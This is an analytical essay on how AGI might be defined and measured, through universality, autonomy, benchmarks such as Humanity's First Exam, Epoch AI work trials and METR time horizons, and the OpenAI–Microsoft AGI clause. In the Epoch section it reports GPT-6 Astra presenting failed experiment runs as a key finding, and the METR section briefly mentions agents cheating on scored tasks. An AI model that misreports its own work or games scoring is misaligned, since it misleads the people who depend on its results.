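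DAF-AGI also includes an unscored audit of who wrote a definition, who decides whether a system meets it, who can check that decision, who gains from the verdict, and who can change the rules. The four-part definition has the advantage that no company wrote it to suit its own product, but nobody is responsible for applying it or keeping it fixed.

The framework needs more testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and says nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same scores. A good profile also doesn't show that a definition measures the right thing. Chollet's definition ties for the best scores, but Aguilera Briones notes a criticism that the ARC-AGI puzzles may mostly measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

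### Combining the four criteria

Even if testers agreed on how to measure universality, autonomy, creativity and learning, they would still need a rule for combining the results. In an invented example with two systems, a score of 6 means that a system does better than six adults in ten.

| Invented system | Universality | Autonomy | Creativity | Learning | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
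| X | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

X wins on the average. But if every score must reach 5, only Y passes.

Other rules also change the order. If learning counts double, X's average falls to 5.6 and Y's stays at 6. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores' product, penalises low scores more heavily than an ordinary average and also gives X about 5.6 and Y 6.

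The four-part definition describes AGI as universal, autonomous, creative *and* able to learn. This favours setting a minimum for every score over taking an average, which would let a strength make up for a weakness. But people can still disagree about the pass mark. If it were 2, both systems would pass, and if it were 7, neither would.

#### Which people to compare with

Aguilera Briones lists several possible comparison groups, including the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in each field and the whole human population. The choice can easily reverse the verdict on the same system. Y beats six adults in ten at creative work, but most adults never write songs or design buildings. Y might beat only one in ten of the people who do these things for a living. If its other scores fell as far, Y would fail badly.

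The best comparison group depends on why someone is asking. Ordinary adults make sense if the question is whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence people have, as it is for Chen and colleagues. If the question is whether the machine could replace an accountant, it should be compared with accountants. Ordinary adults are also a demanding standard for some abilities. Nearly all can learn the routines of a new job and still remember them the next week, so a machine that can't do this would compare poorly with almost any group.

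#### What counts as one system

Suppose the company that makes X also makes Z, which scores 3 each for universality, autonomy and creativity but 9 for learning. If the company takes the better score on each criterion, it can claim that "our AI" scores 9, 8, 7 and 9, which passes easily.

Counting several systems together as one AGI may be legitimate. Aguilera Briones notes that some definitions based on economic value allow "a system, or collection of systems". Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer to build strong specialist systems and combine them, because they doubt that one AI will be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

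But the models have to work together. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to spend a month learning how its wards run and then design a better nursing rota. Z can learn about the wards but can't design the rota. X can design it but can't learn about the wards, so they can do the job together only if X can use what Z has learned. It therefore makes sense to count several models as one system if a user can give them a job without choosing between them, and to test the combination on jobs that need several abilities at once. By this standard, a company couldn't add up the best results of models that have never worked together.

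### The AGI clause

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, argues that AGI won't bring a sudden change in what AI can do, so a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event". At the time, however, such a declaration would have been actionable for Microsoft.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' 36-page contract, which became public as evidence in Elon Musk's court case against Altman, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later technology. OpenAI therefore had both a financial interest in the verdict and the power to give it.

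In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how the charter's wording was too vague for a contract, and how a 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is much easier to check than the charter's definition, but it measures profit instead. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements might pass, and a brilliant system might fail because OpenAI gave it away.

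By August 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Fortune reports that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. OpenAI's staff had also debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Important terms of its agreement with Microsoft still depended on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

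The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they replaced the arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause no longer applied.

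Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms, so the change doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable. A fixed date such as 2032 is certainly easier to enforce, because lawyers can argue for years about whether a system is AGI.

In September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Announcing the AGI era would therefore not cost Microsoft anything.

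### Vague terms and clear cases

A vague term can still have clear cases. The Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, has no exact edge, so people can disagree about whether a town on the outskirts belongs to it. But someone driving there from Chicago knows roughly where to go, is clearly not there yet in Nebraska, and has clearly arrived when crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

AGI has clear cases too. A chess engine isn't AGI by any serious definition. A system that could do every human job better than the people who do it now, and learn new jobs as they appeared, would satisfy nearly every definition except those that require consciousness.

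Toner could accept all of this, since she also thinks the term is clear enough when AGI is far off. She argues that we are now close enough that asking whether we have reached AGI is much less useful than asking a more specific question. That is a good reason to be more precise, but it doesn't make every verdict arbitrary.

Some specific versions of the question already have answers. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd considers defining AGI as AI that people would rather hire than a human for almost any job. He says AI clearly doesn't meet this definition. It still doesn't in December 2026, if only because so many jobs require manual work.

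New evidence can also change the answers. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. A definition based on performance at chosen tasks could support the claim, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's did not. The evidence under Chollet's definition was that the best entry in a 2025 competition had solved only 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That result counted firmly against AI in 2025, but it no longer does, given how well Astra has since done on ARC-AGI-3. The definitions could eventually give the same answer for some system, even if nobody ever chooses between them.

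The four-part definition can also give a clear "no" before anyone agrees on a pass mark. If every criterion is necessary, a system that can't retain anything it learns fails, no matter how well it does on the other three or which group of people it is compared with.

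## Universality: how wide the range of tasks is

Universality can mean doing well at every task a computer could simulate, every task people can do, or every task that comes up in practice. The first range includes guessing the next digit in a pattern that nobody will ever use, the second includes juggling, and the third includes a letting agent's everyday work. A system could be very good by one of these standards and poor by another.

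### Every computable task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formalized the widest meaning of universality. In its model, an agent and an environment take turns, with the environment supplying an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the agent keeps both if it guesses the number of heads correctly. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent works this out after enough rounds and changes its guess.

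An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
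- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

K measures how simple something is. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a tiny program can print it by repeating "0" a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them has to be about as long as the string.

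There are infinitely many environments, so the weights can't all be equal. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but answering 58 would not seem intelligent.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Running every program, starting with the shortest, until one prints the right description doesn't always work, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell them from slow ones. Even after one program prints the description, a shorter one that is still running might print it later.

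A proof by contradiction rules out cleverer methods too. Suppose a program could compute K for any string. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses the first program to find one whose K is at least a million bits, and prints it. The two programs together might take up only 10,000 bits. They would then be a 10,000-bit way of printing a string that supposedly needs at least a million bits, which is impossible. (If the first program were longer than a million bits, the same argument would work with a bigger number.)

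Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggest that testers could approximate it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

### What the weighting rewards

A toy case with only three environments shows how the formula works:

| Environment | K | Weight | Uneven agent's reward | Adds to its score | Even agent's reward | Adds to its score |
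|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | | 0.20 |

The uneven agent scores higher, although it is poor at B and useless at C. Its ordinary average would be lower, at 0.37 compared with the even agent's 0.5. Although the formula covers every environment, an agent can make up for many failures in complicated environments by doing well in a simple one.

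The weights also shrink very quickly. If the shortest program for a task were 1,000 bits long, perfect performance at that task would add at most about 10^−301 to the score. This is partly intentional. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would do better. A low score seems right for a chess computer, but skill at medicine or law would also add almost nothing, since they are hardly simpler than chess. The best defence of the weighting is that an agent could get a very high score only by learning quickly in a huge number of different environments, and such an agent could probably learn medicine too.

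K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of three bits matters in the toy case. If a different language made A the complicated environment, with a K of 5, and C the simple one, with a K of 2, the uneven agent's score would fall to 0.05 and the even agent's would stay at 0.20. Legg and Hutter expect such changes to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language is simple, but they admit nobody has found an elegant solution.

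### The "no free lunch" objection

Some critics argue that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, and Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem against Legg and Hutter.

No learning method does best on average across all problems. For example, suppose you have to predict the last digit of a three-digit binary string from the first two, and all eight possible strings are equally likely. If you see 00, the string could be 000 or 001. Guessing that the last digit will repeat the one before it is right half the time, and so is guessing the opposite or tossing a coin.

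Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, whereas they use unequal ones. Suppose that 000 and 111, which have the simplest patterns, each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six strings share the remaining half equally. After two matching digits, predicting the same digit again is now right three times out of four. An agent that expects simple patterns will beat one that doesn't, provided that the world contains many simple patterns. It seems to, since people find it useful to learn physics and remember regular schedules.

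Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has practically none left for each, so they expect a specialist to beat it. But one skill can serve many tasks, which weakens the argument. A child who learns to read gets better at history, at following recipes and at catching the right bus. Specialists often win at their own speciality, as chess programs do, but a system can be competent at a very wide range of tasks without being the best at any of them.

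They have a stronger case that no finite system could be strong in *every* computable environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain is quite specialised for human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation, but being able to understand something eventually is different from being good at it now. If universality meant doing well at every computable task, nobody would have it, so this meaning works better as a scale than as a requirement for AGI.

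### Simple questions that people can answer

Very hard exams are of limited use for testing universality in the second sense, the ability to do every task that people can do, because most people would fail them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

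The researchers built the test in four steps:

1. They wrote questions that each needed one basic skill, and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote variants of each question that needed the same skill, for example by changing the names or the layout of a picture.
3. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved.
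4. They removed ambiguous questions, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions. About 58% of these include an image.

They then asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. From these answers they calculated how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

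| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
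| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but got all 16 answers right for only 86% of families on average.

Some of that drop is expected because even rare random mistakes add up over repeated tries. A model that made random mistakes in 2.2% of its answers would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because it tends to miss the same questions each time. It gets about 2% of questions wrong practically every time, so asking those again doesn't help, and it gets almost all the others right every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is less consistent. In about 31% of cases, four tries at the same question would include both right and wrong answers.

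About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Another model sorted the errors, and a second one gave almost the same figure. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for getting all 16 right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If language is an "AGI-complete" task, current models haven't fully mastered it, because they still can't reliably count objects such as mugs in an image.

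The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly on their one try, which is worse than the best models did. The selection should have favoured people, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong and most people had got right. They didn't give people the variants or ask them the same question four times, so we don't know whether people would beat 86%. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for models, a model's failure rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

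### Uneven ability

The exam is better evidence that different things are hard for models and for people. Kelly and colleagues compared the accuracy of people and models on 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

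Models can also perform unevenly within a single skill. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and got the other three questions wrong 11 times in total. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix.

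The differences between fields are larger. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports results from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

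Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The model came first overall on their 206 professional tasks, but they still call it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect AI to have less impact. This selection makes sense for someone deciding where AI is worth paying for, but it is a poor way to measure universality because a model's worst fields may be among those left out.

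### Real work

The third meaning, every task that comes up in practice, covers fewer tasks than the second, but these tasks are often harder than exam questions. Someone at work has to find out what a colleague actually wants, locate the right files and decide when the result is good enough.

Epoch AI tested how much of its own staff's work AI models could do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

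That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and someone still has to find the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

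Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

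The result is strong evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work, but "none on any task" sounds worse for the models than it is. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail most of what remains. Epoch is also one small employer with specialised work, and most adults would fail to meet its standard, at least in their first week. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models can replace skilled staff than of whether they have the range of an ordinary person.

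### Whether physical tasks count

All these tests take place on a screen. Many things people can do, including many paid jobs, need a body, so leaving out physical tasks makes universality much easier to achieve.

Chen and colleagues think requiring a body for general intelligence is a bias people apply only to machines. If an alien without a body answered our questions by radio, we would call it intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice for much of his life, and nobody thought his paralysis made him less intelligent. They conclude that the ability to move is separate from general intelligence.

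This argument is convincing about physical ability, but physical tasks also require a lot of thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues with the Coffee Test. A person making coffee in a stranger's kitchen has to guess which cupboard holds the mugs, notice that the machine is unplugged and work out what an unfamiliar button does. Hawking could not have picked up the mug, but he could have told someone else how to make the coffee. A fair test of a model would likewise let it direct a person or a robot that does exactly what it is told.

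Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real-world settings, ran a similar test, Butter-Bench, in 2025. Language models directed a simple robot on errands such as finding and delivering butter, without controlling the fine movements of a hand. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. Those models are more than a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that it hasn't closed. The most common mistake there was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, which would also send a robot to the wrong place.

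Goldfeder and colleagues also mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess. They explain this by evolution, which has shaped how people move over a very long time but has had almost no time to make them good at chess. If that is right, people may underestimate how much of human ability is physical, because the physical part feels effortless.

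Whether to count physical tasks depends on the claim. A claim that a system is intelligent can leave them out, because a system doesn't need limbs to be intelligent. But a claim that a system can do every human task, or can take over most jobs, has to include them. Someone who counts only mental tasks should say "every mental task" rather than "every human task".

### How close current models come

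Current models come closest to being universal in the second sense, as long as the tasks are mental and fairly short and the person setting them can explain what they want. Within those limits, models will attempt nearly any task, and the best ones do better than a typical adult at many tasks. It is harder to say whether they do better at "most" tasks, partly because DeepMind's levels of generality don't specify how many tasks count as "most".

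Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, reached a similar verdict about Claude Fable 5.2, calling it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This sets a high standard of skill but covers a narrow range of tasks, and Mollick acknowledges that it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Mollick also thinks the remaining unevenness is no longer about simple errors. That seems a little too generous, since Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right for only 62% of the visual families in Humanity's First Exam.

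Current AI models don't cover everything that comes up in practice, because most jobs mix tasks the models do well with tasks they do badly or can't do at all. A letting agent, for example, might have 40 emails to answer in a day, and a model could draft nearly all the replies. The agent might also have to decide whether the landlord or the tenant is telling the truth about a broken boiler, and then drive over and look at it.

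## Autonomy: how long and how independently models can work

Autonomy can mean pursuing a goal that someone else has set, choosing how to reach it, or choosing the goal itself. For example, an assistant who organises a colleague's leaving party by working alone through a manager's checklist is pursuing a given goal. An assistant who is told only the date and budget also has to choose the means, such as booking a restaurant or ordering food to the office. An assistant who notices that nobody has planned a party and decides there should be one has set the goal.

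Companies that build agents define an agent by its ability to carry out goals and choose the means. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which centers on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Neither company requires an agent to have goals of its own. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter could mean any of the three abilities.

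### From tool to agent

Along with their levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy, which describe how a person and an AI system divide the work:

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents |
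| 3: Collaborator | Both work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | Training at chess with a program that analyses the games |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Using AI to make scientific discoveries |
| 5: Agent | The AI works entirely on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant, which did not exist when they wrote |

Morris and colleagues treat a system's level of autonomy as a decision about deployment. A more capable system makes higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor will want the learner to drive. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and only let it answer questions. Morris and colleagues would still call it AGI, because they think a system should qualify by what it can do, even if people restrict it for legal or social reasons.

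Current models fit this view well. A programmer can ask a model to explain one line of code, using it as a consultant, or leave the same model to rewrite a whole program overnight, which is close to level 5. But autonomy also requires the ability to work well without supervision. A chatbot from 2023 would have mishandled office work within a day, however much freedom its owner gave it. If autonomy is one of the criteria for AGI, people need to measure this ability.

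Part of that ability is knowing when to stop and ask. Morris and colleagues assume that even a fully autonomous agent knows when to consult people. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone who was changing careers. The older model worked in silence for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. If autonomy were just the number of minutes without help, the older model would win easily, but most people would rather have an assistant who asks that question. (OpenAI picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra asks at the right moment.)

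### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how well models work unaided is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of task that the model can complete, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

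1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.
2. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
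3. An agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that got a good score by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The curve is S-shaped, falling from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. It can be written like this:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

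- t is the length of the task.
- P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1, so the chance of success is 1/2 for any value of k.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run without help, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, and an agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. According to Huxiu, Ethan Mollick found that Astra could work on a single job for several days. Repeating a task does not make it longer, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task.

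The 50% chance of success at a model's horizon is an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try would therefore not help with many of the tasks it failed.

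### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024, or a little over threefold growth each year.

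The trend is much more certain than any single figure, mainly because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

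Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the comparison is rough because of the new tasks.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. An invented agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours shows how much difference this makes. If k is 1, the agent's odds of success double every time the task is half as long:

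| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |

This agent's 80% horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about five minutes. A smaller k would flatten the curve and widen the gaps between these horizons.

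Real curves have been somewhat flatter than this. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for two models from 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

Extending GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

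Huxiu reports a larger gap, from 12 hours at a 50% success rate to 70 minutes at 80%. It presents these figures as GPT-6's "independent working time", the misreading METR warns about. The figures may also belong to a different model, since METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the shorter one is also rising fast. Which one matters depends on how easily someone can catch a failure. A programmer who can test code in a minute may save a lot of time with an agent that succeeds on half its tasks, but even an 80% success rate would be far too low for a pharmacist.

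### Horizons in real work

METR's tasks are easier to hand over than most real work. Their instructions are complete, nobody has to consult a colleague, and a computer can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. The human times are also for people new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ enormously, so a 27-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that models can do 27 hours of a lawyer's work.

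OpenAI has published some evidence from its own research staff. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

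A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed how uneven the intern's abilities were. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. So OpenAI's researchers can't rely on an agent to finish a task that would take a person a few hours, even though it may sometimes finish one that would take days.

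Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. Naam extrapolates METR's results to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's. That puts the real 80% horizon at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. (The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation at 80% success. It is a coincidence that it is so close to METR's 27 hours, which is for 50%.)

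The headline ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the best models anywhere with the ones OpenAI was using. When Naam compares similar models, the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's figure, a difference too large for small errors in the method to explain.

Impossible tasks could explain part of it. Researchers often try ideas that turn out not to work. If a quarter of their tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection. The best way to settle it would be to give people the same tasks, as METR does, and see how often they succeed.

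### Open-ended work

An agent that chooses its own means must also judge whether they are working, and models seem weaker at this than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples of work in METR's November tests that depends on such judgment. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Hong found a similar weakness at Epoch AI, where no model met the standard for employees on any task.

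One likely reason is that developers rely on automatic scoring in training, which doesn't suit this kind of work. A computer can't easily check whether a research direction was worth choosing, and it may take months to find out. Models therefore get far more practice at work with a clear right answer.

Running a business requires this kind of judgment every day. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed running one as a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1,000,000 within several months. Morris and colleagues like the idea of a long, realistic task but worry that rewarding only profit might encourage harmful ways of making money.

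No agent is known to have passed anything like this test. Huxiu reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss alone is weak evidence of bad management, because many new shops lose money while they find customers, and a human manager in the same building might have too. The AI's mistakes are more informative. It fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without considering the consequences. Neither task is technically hard, but a manager has to spend months remembering the rent and checking who else is working while dealing with everything else.

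This also shows why a long-running agent can be much less reliable than its individual decisions. Suppose an agent makes the right decision 99.9% of the time but can't recover from a wrong one. Its chance of getting 1,000 decisions in a row right is about 37%. Real shops can survive a few mistakes, so an agent that noticed and fixed its errors would do much better.

### Whether general intelligence needs its own goals

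Critics of current models often say that AGI must do more than carry out other people's goals. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus list "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI. They argue that current models don't meet this standard because the models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set tasks, evaluate results and correct errors.

These are separate complaints, and the one about persistent goals is the weakest. An operator can give an agent a standing instruction, such as "keep this shop profitable", and the harness can repeat it for months. The goal then persists, although it came from the operator and the agent may pursue it badly.

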